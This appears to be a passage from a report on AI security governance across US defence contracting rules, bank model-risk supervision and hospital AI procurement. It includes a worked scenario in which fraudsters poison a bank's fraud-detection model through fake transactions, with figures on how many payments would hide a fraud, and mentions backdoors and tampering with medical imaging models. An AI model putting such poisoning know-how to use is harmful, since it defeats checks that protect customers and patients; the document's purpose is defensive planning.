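- governance, continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The Pentagon must implement this framework, "to the maximum extent feasible", as "an extension or augmentation" of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including its certification scheme for contractors. The feasibility condition means that it could write new rules for a problem those frameworks can't accommodate. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, leaves out this condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the phrase "an extension or augmentation" to section 1512, but it occurs only in section 1513.

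Even the strictest rules for AI are supposed to stay close to general security rules. For the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to target, contractors may have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. Congress requires the Pentagon to design these additional requirements for all its software where feasible, and allows it to include components specifically for AI.

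### The contractor scheme that AI rules would extend

The certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), checks whether contractors protect unpublished government information. *About CMMC*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new secondary name), explains the two levels now in use. Companies that hold only basic contract information check themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive material, known as controlled unclassified information, check themselves every three years against the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Companies at both levels must confirm each year that they still comply.

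Many companies in the second group would have needed an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, when CMMC Phase II was due to begin. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended this phase and began a 60-day review. It also told its buyers to remove the requirement for outside certification from new tenders and existing contracts, as Byte Back (2026) reported. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) warns that contractors must still meet the NIST requirements and report cyber incidents. Those that falsely say they comply can face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses.

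The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments, so this support is unsurprising. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

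The suspension makes it harder to add AI rules to CMMC, because nobody yet knows what the reformed scheme will look like. Before the suspension, Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicted that the Pentagon would keep CMMC and extend it to AI. This may still happen. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the scheme to become more dynamic and rely less on checks at a single point in time. That would suit AI systems, because a model can behave differently after every update.

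### What a contractor would have to add

So far, section 1513 has not added to contractors' duties. It requires the Pentagon to write rules, which contractors must follow only once the Pentagon has changed its purchasing regulations or taken similar action. However, the current requirements already apply to any AI system that handles controlled information, just as they do to an email server.

Suppose a company with 60 employees trains a model that predicts engine faults in military helicopters. It already complies with the 110 requirements. The table compares those requirements with what the company would probably have to add under section 1513, although the details will depend on the Pentagon's framework.

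| Subject in section 1513 | What the company already does | What it would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Security training, including how to spot insider threats | Lessons on attacks on models, with more advanced training for engineers |
| Supply chain | Little, because SP 800-171 has no section on suppliers in the version that CMMC uses | Records of where models and sensor data came from, and checks for poisoning |
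| Tampering | Access limits and malware scans | Tests for backdoors and for altered sensor readings that hide a fault |
| Theft and exposure | Encryption and access limits for controlled information | The same protection for weights, code and training methods |
| Monitoring and incidents | System logs and incident reports to the Pentagon | Records of the model's behaviour, and a rule for when an odd prediction counts as an incident |

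Extending CMMC to cover theft of model weights would be fairly easy, because the company could put its weights on the servers that already hold controlled information. Covering tampering would be much harder, because SP 800-171 aims to keep information confidential, and an attacker could poison the sensor data without stealing anything. CMMC would therefore need a second purpose.

It would also have to cover more companies. CMMC covers contractors that hold certain government information, while Section 1513 covers any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system for the Pentagon. Its definition of such a system includes source code, model weights and training data. A developer could therefore come under the new rules by selling the Pentagon a commercial model that contains no government information.

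The law limits the burden on contractors, which matters because critics already considered CMMC too expensive for small firms. The Pentagon must tailor the requirements to what each contractor does, so a company that only hosts the helicopter model should not have to check its training data. It must also weigh the benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

Adding AI to CMMC would probably encourage contractors to keep responsibility in one place. Under CMMC, a senior official affirms that the company complies with the whole scheme. If the scheme included AI, that official would have to vouch for the tests on the helicopter model as well as for passwords and firewalls, and would risk a False Claims Act case if the statement was false. The official could rely on two AI specialists in the security team or on a separate unit, but a company with 60 employees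 is unlikely to set one up.

Self-assessment would be a weak check on the AI requirements, because a company without the skill to look for backdoors might honestly report that it had found none.

### Did the Pentagon meet its deadlines?

The act gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to complete the AI security policy under section 1512 and to update Congress on its progress with section 1513. It also required the Pentagon to give Congress, by 31 August, a review of its AI security practices that identified gaps and any further authority or resources the Pentagon needed.

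It is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of these deadlines, since it does not appear to have published the policy, the update or the review. The act doesn't require publication, so the Pentagon may have delivered the update and the review to Congress privately. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the review in early August as due in three weeks, which suggests that it was not finished by then. The missing policy is more of a concern because staff across the department would have to follow it, so it would be harder to introduce unnoticed.

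The framework for contractors has no deadline. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and only recently took effect. If the AI rules take as long, contractors may not have to comply until the early 2030s.

The Pentagon has made some progress on training. Section 1515 of the same act requires it to include AI in its cybersecurity training, and in November a senior official presented plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). If these plans cover attacks on models as well as the use of AI tools, existing staff would learn to protect AI systems.

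Congress may add further duties. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### Which texts require separate staff or money?

| Text | Status in late 2026 | AI-specific security measures | Separate staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
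| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Considerations added to general outcomes | No |
| NIST's overlays | Outline for one of five uses | Existing controls adapted to AI | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against poisoning and other attacks | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | Published, voluntary | 13 principles | No, and training belongs in the existing programme |
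| Section 1512 | In force, with no published policy | Measures against seven kinds of attack | No, but a review must identify any resources needed |
| Section 1513 | In force, with no published framework | A framework for AI that the Pentagon buys | No, but the framework must identify funding |
| CMMC | Self-assessment only | None yet | No separate AI staff |
| Section 1533 | In force | An assessment framework, due in June 2027 | Yes, a team inside the Pentagon |

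Only section 1533 of the defence act requires a dedicated team. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the Pentagon had to set up a "cross-functional team" to assess and oversee AI models by June 2026. The team has another year to write a department-wide framework that must cover the models' performance, testing, security and ethical use. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team, according to Freshfields.

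The team is a weak precedent for a stand-alone AI security unit because security is one of its four subjects, and its main task is to write standards for the department rather than monitor its AI systems every day. Contractors don't have to copy the department's team. The insurer could form a cross-functional team without hiring anyone by having the CISO, a data scientist and a claims manager agree on the requirements a new AI system must meet before launch.

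Section 1513 comes closest to requiring a separate budget. The framework must include a plan that identifies "resource requirements and funding mechanisms", so the Pentagon has to work out what AI security will cost and how to pay for it. It could create a dedicated budget or add the money to existing security programmes.

The security activity that Congress did protect from cuts was general testing. Section 1507 prohibits the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams and red teams unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. The section does not set aside money for the teams. A company could adopt a similar rule for AI security, requiring the CISO to explain the decision to the board before cancelling the yearly prompt injection test.

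These texts are only weak evidence that a single programme works better than two. Legislators and standards bodies often don't prescribe a company's internal structure, because the same rule has to suit a firm with 60 employees and a bank with 60,000. The EU sometimes requires a separate role, as it did for data protection, so its decision not to require one in Article 15 is slightly stronger evidence.

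The insurer's CISO therefore can't tell the finance chief that any of these texts requires a dedicated budget. A more accurate request would list the tasks that a law, a contract or a chosen standard requires, with the cost of each and whether existing staff can do it. If the insurer has agreed to follow EN 304 223, the prompt injection test belongs on that list, whichever budget the money comes from.

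## What changes in banks and insurers?

Large banks had a separate discipline for models long before they had chatbots. They use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look like fraud, so a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. Since 2011, American supervisors have encouraged them to practise model risk management, in which people who did not build a model check it before the bank uses it and keep checking it afterwards. These people work alongside the CISO's department and the third-party risk managers who vet suppliers.

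Most companies that want to test a model against attacks have to find someone who understands models. A large bank already employs such people, although they usually look for honest mistakes rather than sabotage. The bank therefore has to decide how three existing groups should work together and whether a fourth would help. Insurers vary more. European insurers that calculate their required capital with their own models must validate them regularly, but this duty does not cover a claims chatbot.

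### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide risk management into three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk, such as the payments department, together with the technology staff who run its systems. The second is the risk specialists who set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. Model validators normally belong to the second line. The CISO's staff often belong to the first because they operate the firewalls and login systems, and a smaller group in the second line reviews their work.

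JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, describes this kind of arrangement in its annual reports. Its business lines and their technology staff form the first line, and an independent risk management function forms the second. A group independent of the models' owners reviews models before the bank uses them. In an April 2019 letter to shareholders, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 staff working on it. Those figures are old and do not separate the protection of models from other security work.

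An attack on a model can get past all three lines of defence because each looks for something else. Validators check whether the model is accurate, cyber staff check whether an intruder has got in, and auditors check whether both groups followed their procedures. If a fraudster misleads a model by sending it ordinary payments, the cyber staff find no intruder, the validators may blame changing customer habits, and the auditors find that everyone followed procedure.

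### Which American guidance is in force?

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The three supervisors expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

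SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI, including most fraud-detection models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the excluded tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. A bank therefore still needs controls for its chatbot but has to decide for itself which ones to use.

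The guidance does not mention deliberate attacks. The agencies trace model risk to causes such as weak assumptions, complexity and poor data, or to people using a sound model for the wrong purpose. Their principle of "effective challenge" would suit security testing well, though. It means that objective experts criticise a model and have enough independence and influence to get it changed. A CISO's testers often lack that influence over models. The agencies also say that good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a bank can't cite the guidance for or against a separate unit.

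On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that fits generative and agentic AI better. Under the framework, banks should manage what AI adds to existing risks, such as credit or compliance risk, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk (OCC, 2026). It does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The OCC also wants examiners to look at consequences before technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

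Cybersecurity is one of the 16 components of the OCC's supervisory framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that security controls may extend to the integrity of data and models, and that examiners may count an agent's permissions among the places open to attack. The framework does not bind banks, and it only mildly favours an absorbed or embedded arrangement, since a bank can report AI risk under cyber risk and still pay for the work from a dedicated budget.

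PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. If a bank's validators, cyber staff and supplier managers each know only part of the answer, the bank needs to decide who will respond to examiners.

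### How New York applied its existing cyber rule

New York's financial regulator has applied an existing rule to AI. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to assess their cyber risks. In October 2024 the regulator sent these companies a letter explaining how the regulation applies to AI. The letter imposed no new rules, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out. Under the letter, according to Alston & Bird (2024), companies should consider the risks from their own AI, their suppliers' AI and possible weaknesses in AI applications, and should include AI in their incident plans and staff training. The regulator also warned that every supplier involved in gathering data for AI could give attackers a way in, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

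The regulator later wrote about outside suppliers in October 2025 and about AI again on 21 May 2026, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). The two May 2026 letters are mostly about defending against attackers who use AI to find software flaws faster, which NIST calls Thwart. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) lists faster patching, closer work with suppliers, more testing of AI-written code and better monitoring as the main recommendations.

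These letters create no new legal duties either, but companies have good reason to follow them. According to Sidley, the regulator has cited earlier letters in settlements with companies that broke Part 500. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* observes that the May guidance goes beyond the rule's minimum controls "in some instances" without specifying which.

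This could reduce the money for protecting a bank's own models, since a CISO who expects an examiner to ask about patching will pay for faster patching first. The CISO can cite the 2024 letter to argue for reserving some money, because nobody can properly assess weaknesses in the bank's AI without testing for them.

### What the EU requires of AI suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. That includes the home insurer from the earlier examples, if it is in the EU. DORA has no special rules for AI. Under DORA, a developer that offers a model over the internet is a technology supplier, much like a cloud company.

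Before signing a contract, the insurer must assess the supplier and the risk of depending on it too heavily. It must list the contract in a register that supervisors can ask to see. The contract has to cover where the supplier keeps data, how it protects the data and how the insurer can end the agreement. The supplier must also help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the chatbot supports a critical or important function, which paying claims probably is, the insurer also needs the right to audit the supplier and a plan for replacing it. The insurer remains responsible for its own legal duties throughout.

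The duty to help would be useful after a leak of claims files. But DORA does not mention training data or retraining, so the insurer would have to add a clause requiring the developer to announce model updates. DORA's supplier rules also apply only when there is a contract for a service, so they probably don't cover the letter-sorting model, which the engineer downloaded from a stranger.

EU supervisors also oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The insurer may well use its model through one of these companies, but this oversight concerns the supplier's resilience and does not replace a test of the chatbot.

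DORA goes further than Article 15 of the EU AI Act on organisation and money. All but the smallest financial companies must keep technology risk management, control and internal audit suitably separate, using the three lines of defence or a similar model. Management must also set a budget for digital resilience and review it periodically. A general security budget would meet this requirement, as it would NIST's voluntary outcome on resources.

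### Singapore's separate guidelines

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines specifically for AI. They apply to all financial institutions and cover all AI technologies, including generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions must make clear who is accountable for AI risks and manage those risks throughout a system's life, with effort in proportion to the risk. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that outside companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

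According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, institutions have until October 2027 to prepare for the guidelines' parts on oversight and risk systems, and until October 2028 for those on life-cycle controls and staff capability. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would help.

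Singapore's emphasis on accountability would force a bank to make someone, though not necessarily a new team, responsible for risks that its three groups might each leave to the others. The newest British statement is closer to New York's May letters. In November 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published non-binding practices on the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to* (2026).

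### A fraud model from purchase to attack

Suppose a New York bank with 50 billion dollars in assets buys a fraud-detection model. Such purchases are common. In a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and three suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of modelling services, according to Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security*.

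The model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the bank holds any payment with an estimate above 5 per cent until an employee has checked it. Every quarter, the supplier retrains the model on the bank's last three months of payments. The bank labels a payment as fraudulent if a customer reports it and as genuine otherwise. The table shows what each group would typically do.

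| Step | Model validators | Cyber staff | Supplier managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Examine the model's design, data and limits | Review its connection to the payment system | Check the supplier's finances, security and contract |
| Testing | Run it on past payments with known outcomes | Scan the software and try to break in | Collect the supplier's own test reports |
| Monitoring | Compare the share of frauds it stops with an agreed minimum | Watch for intruders and stolen passwords | Track outages and late repairs |
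| Attack | Look for a change in customers or in fraud | Look for a break-in | Ask the supplier whether anything failed |

At approval, the validators, cyber staff and supplier managers each send the supplier questions about its data, and much of this work overlaps. The supplier may answer each questionnaire slightly differently without anyone comparing the answers. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, so validators often must rely on what the supplier tells them. Nobody asks whether an outsider could influence the labels. The validators treat them as facts, the cyber staff protect the database that holds them, and the supplier managers never see them.

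During testing, the validators run the model on past payments, which repeats some of the supplier's work. This is worth paying for because the supplier wants its product to look good. The cyber staff attack the connection and the software, but no one tries to mislead the model by adding payments to its training data.

In a normal month the bank handles 10 million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The model stops 1,600 of these, or 80 per cent, and the validators investigate if the share drops below 75 per cent. The payments department calculates nearly the same figure for its report on fraud losses, so the two groups duplicate each other's work too, and both look only at the overall rate.

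Fraudsters then discover that the bank holds payments to newly opened accounts if the reference contains the words "rental deposit". The bank normally sees 300 such payments in a quarter and 30 of them are fraudulent, so the model puts the chance of fraud at 10 per cent. The fraudsters open several dozen accounts and make 1,200 such payments to one another, passing the same money round. Because nobody complains, the bank labels them all as genuine. The fraud rate for these payments is now 30 in 1,500, or 2 per cent, and after the next retraining the model lets such payments through.

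This is data poisoning without a break-in. The 1,200 payments make up 0.004 per cent of the quarter's training data. A real model weighs many signals, so the fraudsters might need more payments and might fail a few times first. Staff who look for money laundering might also notice the circles, but they would have no particular reason to tell the model validators.

Now the fraudsters advertise flats that don't exist and persuade 100 people a month to pay a deposit of 3,000 dollars. The model misses all 100, and also the ten other rental deposit frauds it used to stop each month. It stops 1,590 of 2,100 frauds, or 76 per cent, still above the minimum. Its success rate for rental deposits has fallen from 100 per cent to zero. Over the quarter the victims lose 900,000 dollars.

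As the victims complain, the bank labels their payments as fraudulent, and after the next retraining the model flags rental deposits again. Because the model recovers, the dip in its performance looks to the validators like the effect of any new scam. The cyber staff find no stolen passwords because the customers made the payments themselves, and the supplier managers see no outage. The fraudsters can repeat the trick with another kind of payment.

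According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework says monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. That suggestion would have helped, but the OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic AI. SR 26-2, which does apply to the fraud model, mentions outlier analysis in less detail.

### What a dedicated AI security team would change

Suppose the bank hires three people to protect its models from attack. At approval, they combine the three questionnaires into one and add a question about who can influence the labels. For the test, they add invented payments to a copy of the training data, ask the supplier to retrain a copy of the model, and count how many payments it takes to hide a fraud. By the simple arithmetic above, 300 would be enough, because 30 frauds in 600 payments is exactly 5 per cent. The team could then propose that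 payments between new accounts count for less in training, or not at all until the accounts are six months old.

The team would also monitor each kind of payment separately, but chance alone would cause some false alarms. If the model normally stops 80 per cent of frauds and a category has ten a month, the model will miss five or more in about 3 per cent of months. If the bank's 2,000 monthly frauds fell evenly into 200 such categories, an alarm set at five misses would produce six or seven false alarms a month. The team could reduce these by raising an alarm only if the category had also received a burst of payments from new accounts. Designing such an alarm requires the validators' statistics and the cyber staff's knowledge of how attackers behave.

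When an alarm goes off, the team would need the authority to stop the next retraining or return to the previous version of the model, which the supplier must have kept. A supplier that serves 20 banks could also notice the same odd payments at several of them, a pattern that one bank's team cannot see.

For a single model, a full team would probably cost more than it saved. If the bank expects one such attack every four years, and the team would prevent the whole loss of 900,000 dollars, the team would save an average of 225,000 dollars a year. If the three specialists cost 750,000 dollars a year, the bank would need at least four models with similar risks to justify the expense. With fewer, it could have a validator and a security analyst work together on this one day a week, with a written procedure and a small reserved sum for tests.

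The team would also need a place in the three lines of defence. If it designs the new rule for training labels, it does first-line work and can't judge independently whether the rule is good enough. SR 26-2 warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, and a stand-alone unit that built and approved its own protections would have the same conflict. The bank could avoid this by putting the specialists in the CISO's department and having the validators challenge their work.

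There appear to be no published figures on whether banks with a dedicated AI security team lose less money to attacks on their models. The agencies based SR 26-2 on "supervisory experience and industry feedback" and gave no loss figures with it. Ordinary fraud statistics would not help either, because they would count the rental scam as 300 customers who fell for a false advertisement. The bank could collect better evidence by noting, in each fraud investigation, whether the model had previously stopped that kind of payment and, if so, what had since changed in its training data.

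## What changes in hospitals and medical-device makers?

Few hospitals employ anyone like a bank's model validators, who can investigate if the bank suspects someone has poisoned its fraud model. Hospitals buy most of their AI, and a small hospital may have one person for all of its IT security. Much of the AI also arrives inside products the hospital already owns. A supplier may switch on an AI feature in the patient-record system or send new software to a scanner without a new contract, so nobody checks the feature first.

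An attack can also injure someone. Suppose a 150-bed hospital (the hospital and its figures below are invented) buys a tool that examines chest X-rays as they arrive and moves those with signs of a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every X-ray. But if an attacker makes the tool miss collapsed lungs, those patients may wait longer than they would have without the tool, because it moves other X-rays ahead of theirs and the staff have come to trust the list.

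The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private health-care organisations that advises the US government, has written the most detailed advice on such purchases. Its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), published in April, covers AI that a hospital buys. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), published in June, covers the oversight of AI security more generally. The American Hospital Association (2026) called the June guide a "must-read". Both guides are voluntary.

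### AI that hospitals buy and AI they build

In its April guide, the council calls the process "an enhancement to, not a replacement of" a hospital's existing supplier checks. Staff who already ask suppliers about passwords and insurance would also ask where the training data came from and how the supplier protects the model from attack. This is an absorbed arrangement, or an embedded one if the hospital hires a specialist to help them. The extra cost is mostly staff time, including two to three days for the council's training course, and sometimes a second copy of the system for testing. The hospital could pay for this from its general security budget or charge the department that wants the tool.

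The process excludes AI that a hospital develops itself, for which the council wants a "separate governance framework". Such a hospital has to do a developer's work as well as a buyer's. It needs data scientists who can control the training data and test the model, and must keep paying them for as long as it uses the model. But a hospital with both bought and in-house AI doesn't need two programmes, because the same security team could follow both sets of procedures. The council's June guide puts both kinds in a single table of responsibilities.

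### How risky is the X-ray tool?

The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. The April guide has four levels:

- Low: a failure would not affect patients, as with email autocomplete.
- Medium: a person reviews everything the AI produces and can correct it.
- High: the AI substantially influences important decisions, and errors could affect several patients.
- Critical: the AI acts with little or no human involvement, and a failure could kill, as with an insulin pump.

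The council gives AI-driven triage as an example of the High level. At this level, a hospital has to obtain formal test results, check for bias, rehearse working without the tool, and send the supplier the full questionnaire. Critical systems also need a written argument that they are clinically safe, and the hospital should consider having them tested independently.

But the two guides classify the X-ray tool differently. A policy template in the June guide lists regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the criteria for the Critical level. The FDA regulates software that analyses medical images, so the tool would move up a level. In April the council warned hospitals not to confuse their own risk levels with a product's regulatory status. The April approach makes more sense, since a regulated tool that only reorders a list is less dangerous than a ventilator that controls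 itself. A hospital that copies both templates without noticing the difference could pay for extra checks it doesn't need.

### The X-ray tool from purchase to retirement

The council divides a product's life into seven phases and assigns 36 tasks in an appendix. The table shows the main additions for the X-ray tool. Here, the head of radiology is what the council calls the "business owner."

| Phase | What the hospital adds | Who does it | Who is accountable |
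|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Compares the tool with non-AI options and sets its risk level | Head of radiology and security staff | CIO or CISO |
| 1. Supplier checks | Asks about training data, bias and attacks on the model | Security and compliance staff | CISO and chief compliance officer |
| 2. Contract | Sets terms for updates, incidents and the use of patient data | Lawyers, procurement staff and privacy officer | General counsel and chief privacy officer |
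| 3. Installation | Tests a separate copy on local X-rays | IT staff and head of radiology | CIO and head of radiology |
| 4. Monitoring | Tracks missed cases and watches for attacks | Radiology, data and security staff | Head of radiology for accuracy, CISO for attacks |
| 5. Incidents | Stops the tool or returns to an earlier version | Incident team, IT staff and supplier | CISO and general counsel for the response, CIO and head of radiology for the recovery |
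| 6. Retirement | Gets its data back and has the supplier destroy its copies | IT and security staff | CIO and CISO |

The CISO is accountable, alone or with others, for 13 of the 36 tasks. The council gives none of them to an AI security specialist. That keeps the process cheap, but it may leave nobody on the list who knows how to attack a model.

This matters most in phase 3. The council wants hospitals to work out before installation how someone could attack the tool, but its table of responsibilities gives this job to the supplier, which knows the model but not the hospital's network. In addition, the council's checklist of attacks is for language models. The council tells hospitals to adapt it for imaging systems but doesn't explain how. Prompt injection hardly matters for the X-ray tool, so the security staff should instead ask whether an intruder could replace the model file, alter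 X-rays on their way to the tool, or use the supplier's remote access to reach patient records.

In phase 5, how quickly the supplier reports an attack affects how many patients are at risk. The sample contract in the April guide allows two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others, while the June guide allows up to 72 hours when someone has compromised a model. At 40 chest X-rays a day, the tool would sort about three in two hours and 120 in 72 hours. The hospital should ask for the shorter limit.

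Stopping the X-ray tool is fairly safe, because radiologists can go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, with the requesting doctors marking urgent cases, but stopping an AI-controlled ventilator could kill the patient. The council therefore recommends restricting a system in stages, with a plan for continuing care at each stage, and testing the hospital's manual procedures at least once a year. After an attack on the X-ray tool, somebody also has to find the patients whose X-rays it sorted wrongly. Under US rules, the hospital must report a death that a device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer. A CISO from another industry would probably not know these rules, so the hospital's incident plan should name a clinician and a compliance officer as well as security staff.

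### When the supplier updates the model

A supplier's update can look routine but change how the X-ray tool behaves. The council suggests that contracts require 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of urgent security patches. The hospital should have the right to delay or reject an update, and the supplier should help it go back to the old version. IT staff install the update on the test copy first, and radiology staff check the results. Afterwards, IT and security staff check the settings, because major updates often restore a supplier's defaults and could, for example, switch off a login check unnoticed.

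The FDA can approve some model changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The hospital's compliance staff should therefore ask whether each update falls within the plan. The hospital still needs to test the update locally, since the manufacturer may have tested it on different scanners and patients.

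A small hospital has too few cases for a precise test, though. Suppose it has 60 old X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The old version found 57, and the new version finds 54, missing the same three and three more. If both versions were equally good, all three changes would be for the worse one time in eight. Three extra misses are therefore too few to show whether the update is worse, so the hospital should ask the supplier for results from a larger test. It could also run the new version in the background for a few weeks, as the council suggests for riskier systems, and compare its output with what the radiologists find.

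### When the supplier will not disclose its training data

Suppliers may refuse to describe their training data because it is a trade secret. Under the June guide, the hospital then decides how detailed a summary it needs. For the X-ray tool, security and compliance staff could ask how many hospitals supplied the images, which scanners took them, who labelled them, and who could have changed the images or labels. The supplier can answer these questions without handing over any X-rays. The contract should also require notice if the supplier changes its data sources.

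Tests on the hospital's own X-rays can partly make up for missing answers. They may show that the tool does badly on older patients or images from portable scanners, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor.

If the supplier refuses even a summary, the hospital can reject the tool, or approve it with conditions and record the remaining risk. Under the council's rule for such conflicts, a security risk that could endanger patients rules out a tool, whatever its clinical benefit, unless the hospital has reduced that risk. Taken literally, this could exclude most AI tools that affect care, since no hospital can prove that a model has no backdoor. The council also allows hospitals to weigh benefits, risks and other protections when people disagree, which is more workable. One such protection is the radiologist's own reading of every X-ray. If two tools are equally accurate, the hospital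 should buy from the supplier that discloses more.

### What the FDA requires of device makers

Device makers have to follow binding rules. Section 524B of the main US law on drugs and devices applies to applications that manufacturers have submitted since 29 March 2023 to sell a "cyber device". Such a device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker of the X-ray tool must:

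- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- design and maintain the tool in a way that gives reasonable assurance that it is secure, and provide patches
- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the tool

A device that the FDA authorised before these requirements took effect is exempt until its maker changes it enough to need a new review. The hospital's new tool may therefore receive images from an old X-ray machine that never had to meet them.

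Section 524B requires the maker to give the software list to the FDA, not to hospitals, so the hospital should ask for it in the contract. The list would name the library that runs the model, for example, but not the X-rays the model was trained on. The law does not require an AI bill of materials, which would also summarise the training data, but the council wants suppliers to provide one for High and Critical systems.

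The FDA explains what evidence it expects in its guidance on device cybersecurity, which it revised in June 2025. It recommends that makers analyse possible attacks, test the device against them and state how long each software component will receive support. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report accuracy for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device after the sale. It also lists security threats such as data poisoning, model theft and altered inputs, and recommends that makers explain how they protect the device from those that apply. FDA guidance is not binding, and a draft shows only what the agency proposes, so makers should check for a final version before preparing an application.

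Under the draft, the AI evidence would go into the same application as the rest of the security evidence. The maker's security engineers, model developers and regulatory staff would have to describe the tool consistently, which is easier if the AI specialists work inside the product security team. The maker also has to pay for patches for as long as it supports the device, so a budget that covers only the application would be too small.

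Friedman (2025) reported in *Health sector group previews guidance on AI challenges through cybersecurity lens* that the council also planned guidance for 2026 on building secure AI. This guidance may give device makers more help.

Hospitals should check the legal details in the council's guides before copying them. The April guide tells hospitals to make suppliers comply with the "PATCH Act", a 2022 bill that never became law under that name, although Congress put parts of it into section 524B. The guide also lists as references the 2023 versions of the FDA's guidance on cybersecurity and on change control plans, which the agency had already replaced.

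### Can small hospitals afford this?

In its June guide, the council scales the work to the size of the hospital, because one with a single security employee may be unable to run another programme. It recommends that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI oversight to an existing committee, such as the one for patient safety. An existing leader, such as the CIO or compliance officer, can coordinate the work part-time. For hospitals with 200 to 500 beds, the council recommends a permanent subcommittee with at least clinical, security, privacy and legal members. Larger hospitals should have a dedicated committee that reports to the board, with working groups for clinical AI, cybersecurity, ethics and suppliers.

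These recommendations don't call for a head of AI security or an AI security budget at hospitals of any size. A committee can approve a test, but the hospital still needs someone to run it.

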